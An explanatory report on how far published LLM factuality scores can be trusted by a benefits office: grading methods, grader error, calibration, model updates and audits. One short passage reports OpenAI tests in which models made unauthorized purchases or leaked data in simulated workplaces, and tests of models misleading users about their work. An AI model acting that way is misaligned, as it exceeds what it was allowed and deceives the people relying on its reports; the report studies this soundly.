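A model can get a high FActScore by writing very little. The researchers behind LongFact proposed a score, F1@K, that also counts missing information. For an answer with N claims, S of them supported:

Precision = S / N

Recall up to K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

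F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims that the evaluator thinks a reader wants. With K = 64, an answer with 18 of 20 claims supported has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.28, so its F1 is about 0.43. An answer with 64 of 80 claims supported has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.89. The second answer scores about twice as high, even though it has 16 unsupported claims and the first has only two.

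The ranking depends on K. At K = 20, the short answer scores 0.90 and the longer one 0.89, but at K = 21 the short answer falls to 0.88 and ranks second. K = 64 may suit someone who wants a full account of a historical event. It doesn't suit a resident who asks which papers to bring, because a perfect reply with three claims would score 0.09.

F1@K can encourage guessing, as SimpleQA's F-score does. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K) and, by the same rule, an extra claim is worth adding if its chance of being supported is more than half the current F1. For the short answer, that threshold is 21%.

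One alternative is to decide for each question what a good answer must contain. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of four factuality tests from Google, does this for questions about images. Human annotators list the essential facts for each question, and an answer passes only if it covers them and contains no contradictions. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57%, compared with 60% and 65% for GPT-5. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 46% and 44%, but Gemini 3 Pro made more false statements and GPT-5 left out more. The office could write such lists for its most common questions, which would take caseworkers some time but would remove the need to choose a K.

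### Weights, references and unsupported claims

Claim-by-claim scores usually give every claim the same weight. A reply with ten claims scores 90% whether its one error is a benefits office's closing time or the income limit for applicants. A model can also raise its score by adding true but useless statements. If 8 of 10 claims are supported and the model adds ten true statements like "Many households pay rent every month", the score rises from 80% to 90%.

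Stricter rules can give trivial errors too much weight. In an example from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a model's description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's name was in white instead of black.

A claim that the reference source doesn't support may still be true. Min and colleagues looked at 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported claims. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. Another seven were missing from pages that would probably have mentioned them if they were true, such as a film role that appears on neither the actor's page nor the film's. Five were opinions, often copied from Wikipedia itself. In three cases the annotators had made a mistake, such as missing a fact on a different page. One claim was irrelevant, and Wikipedia contradicted itself on another. So about two-thirds of the 30 claims were probably false, though the sample is too small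 for a precise figure.

Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are unusually easy to check claim by claim, which is partly why Min and colleagues chose them. Benefits rules are harder to check because they come from several authorities. If the grader has only the city's website, it will mark a true statement about a state rule as unsupported. If the website still shows last year's income limit, a model that repeats it gets credit for a false claim.

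### When the grader is wrong

The effect of a grader's mistakes depends on the share of claims that are false. Let f be that share, d the share of false claims the grader catches, and w the share of true claims it wrongly flags.

Reported error rate = f × d + (1 − f) × w

Suppose 5% of the claims are false, and the grader misses a fifth of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. The reported rate of false claims is then 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875, or 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged claims are true.

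The same grader would report a 5% rate of false claims for a model that made none. At a true rate of 20%, its false alarms and missed errors cancel out, and at 40% it would report only 35%. False alarms make up a larger share of the reported rate as the model improves. If a developer halved the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 8.75% to 6.9%.

The formula can also be turned around:

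f = (reported rate − w) / (d − w)

The supplier's slide could show "92% factual" with either 4% or 14% of the claims false, depending on the grader. The 4% figure assumes the grader above, and the 14% figure assumes a lenient one that catches half the false claims and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones.

To tell them apart, the supplier would have to have people check a random sample of the grader's verdicts, including claims it passed. Checking only the flagged claims would reveal the false alarms but none of the misses. Misses are hard to measure when a model makes few false claims. In the example with 5% of claims false, a sample of 500 passed claims would contain only five or six false ones.

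Real graders can be worse than the one in the invented example. In the FACTS image test, the automated grader found 78% of the contradictions that human annotators had marked, close to the rate in the example, but 37% of the contradictions it reported were false alarms.

### Longer answers

Min and colleagues found that, for all three systems, claims near the end of a biography were much less likely to be supported than those near the beginning. They suggest two causes. A biography usually opens with facts that appear often in training text, such as nationality and profession, and moves on to more obscure ones, which are harder to get right. An early mistake can also lead to later ones, because the model continues from what it has already written. A shorter answer would leave out the harder facts, and asking for each fact separately might keep one mistake from leading to others.

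Two models with the same precision can make very different numbers of errors. The automated graders rated about 40% of claims as supported for both Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small open models. Alpaca wrote about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46, so a Vicuna biography had roughly 27 unsupported claims and 18 supported ones, compared with 10 and 7 for Alpaca. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of claims and the share of abstentions alongside the score.

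Length matters even more when one false claim fails the whole answer, because each added claim is another chance to fail. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims passes about 90% of the time, and one with 40 claims passes about 67% of the time. Whole-answer scores are therefore hard to compare between models that write answers of different lengths, and they don't measure the share of claims that are true.

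### Truth and faithfulness to a supplied document

When the benefits office puts its rules into the prompt and tells the model to use nothing else, the grader has to judge whether the reply is faithful to those rules rather than whether it is true. If the office supplies last year's rules by mistake, a reply that gives the old income limit of $1,900 is faithful but false. If the model learned the new limit elsewhere and answers $2,100, the reply is correct but breaks the instruction to use only the supplied rules.

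*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google test of faithfulness. Each of its 1,719 tasks has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as summarizing the document or answering a question about it, and an instruction to rely only on the document. The documents cover fields such as finance, law and medicine. The task writers avoided requests that needed expert knowledge or mathematics, so the test mostly measures whether a model sticks to its source.

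An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. This rule alone would reward vagueness, so the graders first reject answers that don't adequately address the request and count them as inaccurate. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the document but doesn't explain the drop.

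*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives 83.6% as the leading score in the first results, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If every answer had 20 independent claims and passed only when all of them were supported, about 99.1% of claims would have to be supported to reach that score. A FActScore of 83.6% would mean that about one claim in six was unsupported.

Three language models grade the answers, and the score is the average of their verdicts. Jacovi and colleagues use graders from different companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) because models tend to favor their own output. They tried seven prompts for each grader on 402 answers that people had labelled, 87% of them as faithful. Even with the best prompts, the graders made many mistakes.

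| Grader | Unfaithful answers passed | Faithful answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |

A grader that passed every answer would have been right 87% of the time, at least as often as any of the three graders. This is why the researchers chose prompts by a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful answers equal weight. On average, the graders passed 89% of the faithful answers and 45% of the unfaithful ones. If they made mistakes at the same rates for two models, a real difference of ten percentage points between those models would shrink to about 4.4 points in the average score. The test can still rank models correctly, but it understates the differences between them.

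*The FACTS Leaderboard* uses a version of the test with improved graders. The December 2025 results also show that faithfulness to a document has little to do with knowing facts. The table gives accuracy on three of the four tests.

| Model | Supplied document | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
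| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored far lower than o3 on factual knowledge but was almost twice as likely to stick to a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, an average of four tests, with 68.8 to second-place Gemini 2.5 Pro's 62.1. But on supplied documents it scored about five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than the uncertainty in the two figures can explain. If the office were choosing among these models for work with supplied documents, the overall score would lead it to the wrong one.

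### HalluHard: does the cited source support the claim?

Some services let the model choose its own sources and cite them. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test models used this way. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every request includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

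For each cited claim, the grader checks whether the source exists and matches the citation, and whether it supports what the model wrote. The grader can run up to five rounds of searches and read whole web pages and PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check, so the hallucination rate is the share of cited, checkable claims that fail. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations, and checked up to five claims per answer. In coding, they counted the share of answers that contained a non-existent package or function, or a similar error. Checking code claim by claim had not worked, because a function the model defined elsewhere in its answer looked invented when seen alone.

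| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025. The much smaller GPT-5-nano had the highest average hallucination rate, 85.1%. HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives a rate of about 30% with web search for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which fits Claude Opus 4.5 but is too low for GPT-5.2.

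Web search helped in most fields, though not with law for GPT-5.2 or coding for Claude Opus 4.5. It mainly stopped the models from inventing sources. On research questions, the share of claims with a wrong or non-existent source fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the cited source still did not support the claim in 51.6% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. A caseworker who confirms that a cited document exists therefore still has to read the passage to check that it supports the claim.

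The difference between the two models may partly come from the sources they choose. Claude Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Many of those papers are PDFs that the models could not open from the search results, and a model that writes about a paper from its abstract alone can easily get the details wrong.

These rates don't measure the share of statements that are false, because a true claim fails if the model attaches the wrong source to it or if the source only partly supports it. In the legal questions, a wrong year in an otherwise correct citation is enough to fail a claim. The averages also combine the share of claims that fail in three fields with the share of whole answers that fail in coding. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models reached a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact without web search, while GPT-5 averaged 71.8%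 on HalluHard. LongFact asks about well-documented topics and HalluHard often asks about obscure ones under stricter rules, so a supplier could truthfully quote either figure.

The grader's errors also make the reported rate uncertain. It disagreed with the students on about 12% of claims when judging whether a source supported them. If the reported rate were 30%, the true rate would be about 18% if all of those disagreements were false alarms and about 42% if all were misses. The true rate is probably well inside that range, since graders usually make both kinds of mistake.

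In the three fields with citations, the rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think the models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the text they read before each answer. On research questions, only 4% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn appeared again later, depending on the model, so repetition can explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been more specific. In coding, the rates fell, probably because the conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one part of it.

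More reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2%, but the number of different sources the model cited rose from 734 at the low setting to 1,073 at high. If the error rate stays the same, a longer answer with more citations will contain more bad ones for the reader to find.

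In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and papers that were either real but obscure or invented. The models were more likely to abstain when the item did not exist, and more likely to make up details when it was real but rarely mentioned. The researchers suspect that a few mentions in the training text are enough for a model to attempt an answer but not to get it right.

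## Whether a published score describes the model being served

The figures on the supplier's slide come from testing one version of a model with particular settings. The benefits office will send its requests to whatever the provider later runs under the same name. The figures are useful to the office only if that model behaves much like the tested one, and the office can see very little of what might make them differ.

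### What developers report

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes their tests and safeguards. Few of these cards give information about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration score in nine reports. Those nine did not include OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, but the hallucination sections of those two cards have no calibration score either. The review also does not cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, whose cards may differ.

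Developers publish more about factuality. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse the web, and had a language model with web access look for errors in the replies. OpenAI charted these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
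| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Two of these models have "GPT-5" in their names, and one made major errors in more than twice as many replies as the other. A slide labeled only "GPT-5" could refer to either model.

OpenAI checked its grader by having people judge the same claims, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch errors that people had missed. But if the claims had been a random sample of gpt-5-thinking's, the grader would have flagged only about 4.5% of them, the model's reported error rate. To reach 25% disagreement, people would have had to reject at least another 20% that the grader passed. The sample probably contained far more errors than gpt-5-thinking's replies do, in which case the 75% agreement gives little idea of how far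 off the 4.5% might be.

OpenAI also tested the same model with browsing on, using prompts from LongFact and FActScore, and put the share of incorrect claims at 1.0% or less. On SimpleQA without web access, the model got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong. A supplier could therefore truthfully call gpt-5-thinking 99% factual, 95% factual or 55% accurate. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT uses browsing by default while many API requests don't, so a customer who sends requests without browsing shouldn't expect the ChatGPT figures.

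For its next major model, OpenAI chose harder prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured how often a new reply contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. OpenAI expects the error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use and warns against treating them as production rates. OpenAI had already built a test this way for GPT-4, using real-world data flagged as not factual, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding such errors.

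As with short-answer tests, choosing questions that earlier models failed puts those models at a disadvantage, which may explain part of Astra's lead. Users also report only the errors they notice, and residents usually won't notice that an income limit is wrong.

Published scores can also be wrong. Nineteen days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the test.

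### Search, instructions and reasoning effort

The same model weights can produce quite different results depending on the system they run in. For example, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard.

Standing instructions can matter as much. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces where they could make unauthorized purchases, leak data or do other damage. GPT-5.6 Sol did one of these things in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI added a policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. The same policy barely changed Astra's rate, which went from 3.4% to 3.0%. An instruction that a customer needed with one model may therefore do almost nothing for its successor, or the reverse.

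Some of OpenAI's other tests measured whether models mislead users about their work. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard developer prompt that it includes in all its own products to prevent such behavior. The results may be closer to what an API customer gets than to what a ChatGPT user gets, because API customers write their own instructions. The office would have to find out whether its own system prompt also prevents this behavior.

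Reasoning effort can change a comparison between models. Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on the conversations with reported errors was particularly large at very low latency and reasoning settings. A buyer who saw only those results would overestimate the advantage at higher effort. A buyer who chose a model by its high-effort score and then lowered the effort to save money would underestimate the difference between the two.

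### Training for a kinder tone

A supplier might train the model further before selling the service, perhaps to make it sound kinder to people who are behind on their rent. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) measured how such training affects accuracy. They rewrote the language models' replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer, keeping the content the same. They then trained four open models and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o.

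The warmer models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.2 on a set about conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than these averages for plain questions.

After the training, the five models did about as well as before on MMLU and the mathematics problems of GSM8K, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A supplier who repeated only those two tests would not have noticed anything wrong with the other four.

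The gap was wider for questions that resemble residents' messages. When the user mentioned being sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points for the same questions with no personal remark. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the gap was 11 points.

The warm tone itself seems to cause the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect than training, but it still raised one model's error rate by as much as 14 points when the user held a false belief. The office could cause the same problem by adding "be warm and reassuring" to its instructions. The experiment trained for tone alone, so a developer that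 trains for warmth and accuracy together may avoid the loss.

### Updates under the same name

Providers also change models after release. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the figures it published at launch.

In the best-known attempt to measure such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The share of GPT-4's code answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

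Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the researchers had measured a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. The prime test had used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite", so neither was really working out the answer. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped even correct programs from running directly.

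Chen and his co-authors later repeated the prime test with equal numbers of primes and composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, so the choice of numbers doesn't explain the whole drop. They attributed part of the drop to the June version less often following instructions to reason step by step.

The distinction between behavior and ability matters less to a customer than to a researcher. If the office's software had been running GPT-4's code, it would have stopped working in June, whatever the model could still do. The distinction does affect the remedy, because the office can fix a change of format by rewording the prompt or adjusting its software, but it can't restore knowledge the model has lost.

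The office's re-test could be one-sided too. If it consists mainly of households that qualify for help, a model that starts saying "you qualify" more often will appear to improve, even though it misleads more of the households that don't.

### The same model on other companies' servers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can sell access to it under the same name. Some store the weights at lower numerical precision, such as 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16. This saves memory and money, and usually changes the answers a little. A company could also change the weights themselves or add a watermark.

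Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) devised a way to detect such differences from text alone, which they describe in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several replies from each. If both run the same model in the same way, a reply from one source should resemble a reply from the other as closely as two replies from the same source resemble each other. The measure of the difference is called the maximum mean discrepancy:

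MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are replies from the trusted copy, y and y′ are replies from the API, k is a score for how similar two texts are, and E stands for the average. Suppose the prompt asks for the income limit, and k is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise. If the trusted copy says $2,100 in 70% of its replies and $1,900 in the other 30%, while the API gives each figure half the time, then MMD² is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the two sources had the same distribution, it would be 0. Small samples rarely give exactly 0 even then, so the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and checks how often the shuffled groups give a value at least as large as the original.

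Gao and colleagues' test compares texts position by position, so replies that partly match get partial credit. With an average of ten replies per prompt, its median detection rate across a range of alterations was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. At a 5% significance level, one or two of the 31 would be flagged by chance.

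The test can detect a different distribution of replies, but it doesn't show whether the replies are worse or what the host changed. If the developer keeps the weights, the office also has no trusted copy of the model to compare against. It could instead save a few thousand replies on the day it evaluates the model and compare later replies with them. Nobody would have to mark any answers, so caseworkers would need to get involved only if the comparison finds a change.

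### Tests through an API and tests of an app

Companies sometimes dismiss bad results because the testers used an API rather than the consumer app. From February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok through their APIs about claims it was about to debunk. It counted 39 major errors in five months, such as identifying AI-generated pictures as real. OpenAI responded that Full Fact had not tested the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said the charity had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website had consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them.

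Google's comparison is weak evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company. By then Full Fact had published articles debunking the claims, and the trial had shown that models often switch to a correct answer once such an article is online. But Full Fact can't rule out that the apps would have done better on the first day. It also called ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying an exact version, so nobody can repeat that part of the trial under the same conditions.

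The same dispute arose before the 2026 midterm elections in the United States. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and Claude gave wrong or outdated information on a third of voting questions. An Anthropic spokesman said some of Claude's key safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used an API. The nonprofit replied that a separate internal study had found comparable results from Claude's API and website.

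The office will use the API, so this objection instead gives it more reason to doubt a good score that came from an app. A result from the API is closer to what residents would get, and the office would itself have to build any safeguard that exists only in the app.

An app can also use stored information about the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on the blog of CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, presents preliminary results from a study of 160 American ChatGPT users. Just before those elections, researchers asked them to put the same political questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer's partisan slant on a seven-point scale. Two answers differed by about 0.1 points more when one was given with memory on than when both were given with it off. Answers with memory on also leaned slightly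 towards the user's own party.

The effect is small and concerns slant, not accuracy. The design is still worth copying because the researchers measured how much two answers differ when nothing has changed, and subtracted that from the difference they were studying. Without this step, they could have mistaken ordinary randomness for an effect of memory.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

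For Full Fact's next project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the five chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the testing began in mid-July.

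When Full Fact questioned the chatbots, many of their answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive topics. But some answers changed from day to day. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2022 on some days and 2025 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Other errors came from old information. DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, weeks after Andy Burnham had taken over.

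When asked how much money asylum seekers receive, several chatbots quoted a weekly rate of £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude sometimes presented the old rate as current. Some chatbots also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The office faces a similar problem, since a model might give a resident another city's income limit.

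A full record of 22 questions put to five chatbots once a day for 70 days would hold 7,700 answers. That many repeats can show clearly how often an answer changes, but not how accurate a chatbot is on other subjects, because they cover only 22 questions.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the provider has changed the model. The answer may differ because the model's output is sampled at random, or because a chatbot with web search found another page. Asking each question several times each day would help to separate these causes. A chatbot that gives 2025 as the answer in seven replies out of ten every day is inconsistent but unchanged. If the answer is always 2025 until Thursday and always 2022 from Friday, the model or its sources have changed.

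Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes the charity's project without specifying whether the questions go through apps or APIs. This affects what an API customer can learn from the results, because a chatbot app may search the web automatically, while the customer's model would do so only if the customer had set it up that way.

### How large a change a re-test can detect

The office can repeat its own evaluation every few months, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose the model gets 70% of 500 questions right in January, and the office tests it again in June with 500 new questions of the same kind. The standard error of the difference between the two accuracies is

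√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.029

To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the difference has to be at least 1.96 times its standard error, or 5.7 percentage points. A drop from 70% to 66% could easily be chance. Even if the model had really become 5.7 points worse, the test would show a significant drop only about half the time. The real drop would have to be about eight points for the office to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

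Using the same 500 questions both times usually works better, because it removes the luck of getting an easier or harder set. The office compares the two results for each question. Let b be the number of questions that the model got right in January and wrong in June, and c the number that went the other way. Questions with the same result both times say nothing about a change. If the model hasn't changed, b and c should be roughly equal, and the difference is significant when

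|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c)

If 50 questions changed result, b and c have to differ by about 14, for example 32 against 18. That is a 2.8-point change in accuracy, half of what the office needed with new questions.

How much pairing the questions helps depends on how random the model's answers are. Suppose the model always gets the same 60% of the questions right, always gets another 20% wrong, and has an even chance on the rest. Its accuracy is 70%, and about 50 of the 500 questions will change result between two runs, as in the example. But if the model had a 70% chance of being right on every question, about 210 would change, and the office would need a difference of 5.7 points, the same as without pairing.

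On some questions, real models are about as likely to give one answer as the other. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

Repeating each question reduces this noise. In the example where the model has an even chance on 20% of the questions, asking every question ten times in January and ten times in June would lower the detectable difference from 2.8 points to 0.9. This would take 5,000 requests each time, which is affordable if the replies are short and a program can mark them, but not if caseworkers have to. The result would also apply only to those 500 questions. A provider's update could leave them unaffected and still make answers on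 other topics worse, such as those about student households.

If the office tests every month, it should expect some false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, an unchanged model has a 46% chance of triggering at least one within a year. It is sensible to rerun the test after an alarm before changing anything.

The office sends replies to residents only when their confidence is 95% or more, so the error rate among those replies may matter more than overall accuracy. Suppose 300 of the 500 replies qualify and 15 of them are wrong. That is an error rate of 5%, the most the managers can tolerate. If the next test finds 22 errors among 300, the rate has risen to 7.3%, but the increase could well be chance. The office would need a much larger sample of high-confidence replies to tell whether it is still within its limit.

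The questions also go out of date. When the city changes the income limit, the office has to update its reference answers, or it will mark the model's correct answers wrong. It should also exclude those questions when it compares results with earlier runs, because a rule change can alter the model's score even when the model is the same.

### What outside tests can't settle

Even a perfect re-test only compares answers to the questions somebody asked. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can't properly assess a system. Such an auditor can find failures but can't show that there are none, and the inputs they chose may give them a misleading picture. They also can't examine the system's parts separately. If a dangerous answer doesn't appear, they can't tell whether the model wouldn't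 produce it or a filter removed it, and another product that uses the same model may not have that filter.

Casper and his co-authors describe two further kinds of access. Auditors with access to the weights and activations can search for failures more efficiently, look at how the model arrives at an answer, and train it further to see whether unwanted abilities come back. Auditors with access to documents, training data and details of how the company runs the model can find out what the company has tested and changed. Companies object that this could expose trade secrets or lead to stolen weights. Casper and his co-authors reply that auditors could work on the company's premises or through restricted tools, without taking a copy away.

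The AI industry seems to be becoming more open to outside audits. Full Fact cites the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC that most people in the debate now accept the need for auditors who can examine a company's systems.

Checking whether the provider still runs the tested version takes less access than a full safety audit. An auditor could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with one from the servers that answer customers' requests. They would also have to compare the numerical precision, the hidden instructions and the filters, since any of these can change while the weights stay the same. The office can't do any of this through the API, but it can ask the supplier for a dated model version, a record of the settings behind the score, and a contract that requires notice before either changes.

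## Whether scores carry over to new questions and specialist fields

Even if the supplier can prove that the office will get exactly the tested model with the same settings, the test scores come from other people's questions. They apply to residents' questions only if the model's accuracy and confidence follow the same pattern on both.

An overall calibration score can hide large errors in particular subjects. Suppose a test has 200 general questions and 100 legal ones, and the model gives every answer 80% confidence. It gets 180 of the general questions right (90%) and 60 of the legal ones (60%). That makes 240 out of 300, or 80%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But the model is underconfident by 10 percentage points on general questions and overconfident by 20 on legal ones. To find these errors, the evaluator has to split the answers by subject, because all 300 have the same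 confidence and would fall into the same bin however many bins were used.

Residents mostly ask about rules. If four in five of their questions were like the legal ones, the model would be right on 66% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence, even though the supplier had reported the test correctly.

### Legal questions

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) measured how errors and calibration vary within law. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the American federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where most cases start. They wrote fourteen kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what legal principle it established, and sent more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The models answered from memory, unlike commercial legal research tools, which search case databases.

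For nine kinds of question, the researchers could compare the answers with existing records. GPT-4 got 58% of these questions wrong and Llama 2 got 88% wrong. For the other five kinds, they had no answer key, so they asked each question twice and counted contradictions. This gives only a minimum error rate, because a model that makes the same mistake twice doesn't contradict itself.

The confidence figure was sampling agreement, the share of ten random answers that matched the model's answer at temperature 0. Over the nine kinds of question, the ECE was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 therefore had the fewest errors but only the third-best calibration. The results for individual tasks vary much more. These are for questions that the researchers asked directly, without worked examples in the prompt:

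| Task and court | GPT-4 errors | GPT-4 ECE | PaLM 2 errors | PaLM 2 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the court, Supreme Court | 0% | 0.000 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Name the court, appeals | 49% | 0.362 | 70% | 0.184 |
| Name the court, district | 83% | 0.133 | 84% | 0.132 |
| Give the citation, appeals | 73% | 0.143 | 100% | 0.004 |
| Name the opinion's author, Supreme Court | 80% | 0.443 | 82% | 0.130 |
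| Say whether two Supreme Court cases agree | 46% | 0.369 | 47% | 0.165 |

The first row is perfect because the question reveals the answer. It includes the case's citation, and the books cited for Supreme Court cases contain only that court's decisions. A test with many such questions would make any model look well calibrated.

GPT-4 was better calibrated on district courts than on appeals courts, although it made many more errors on district courts. Dahl and colleagues found that the models were overconfident throughout, so adding the ECE to the accuracy gives a rough average confidence. For GPT-4, this is about 87% on appeals courts and 30% on district courts. Confidence was probably lower on district courts because there are 94 of them and only 13 appeals courts, so wrong answers had more room to vary and agreed less often.

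Agreement between repeated samples also misleads when a few well-known names dominate a field, because the samples can agree on a wrong name. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the models named some justices far more often than their share of opinions warranted. Llama 2, for example, favored Justice Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion.

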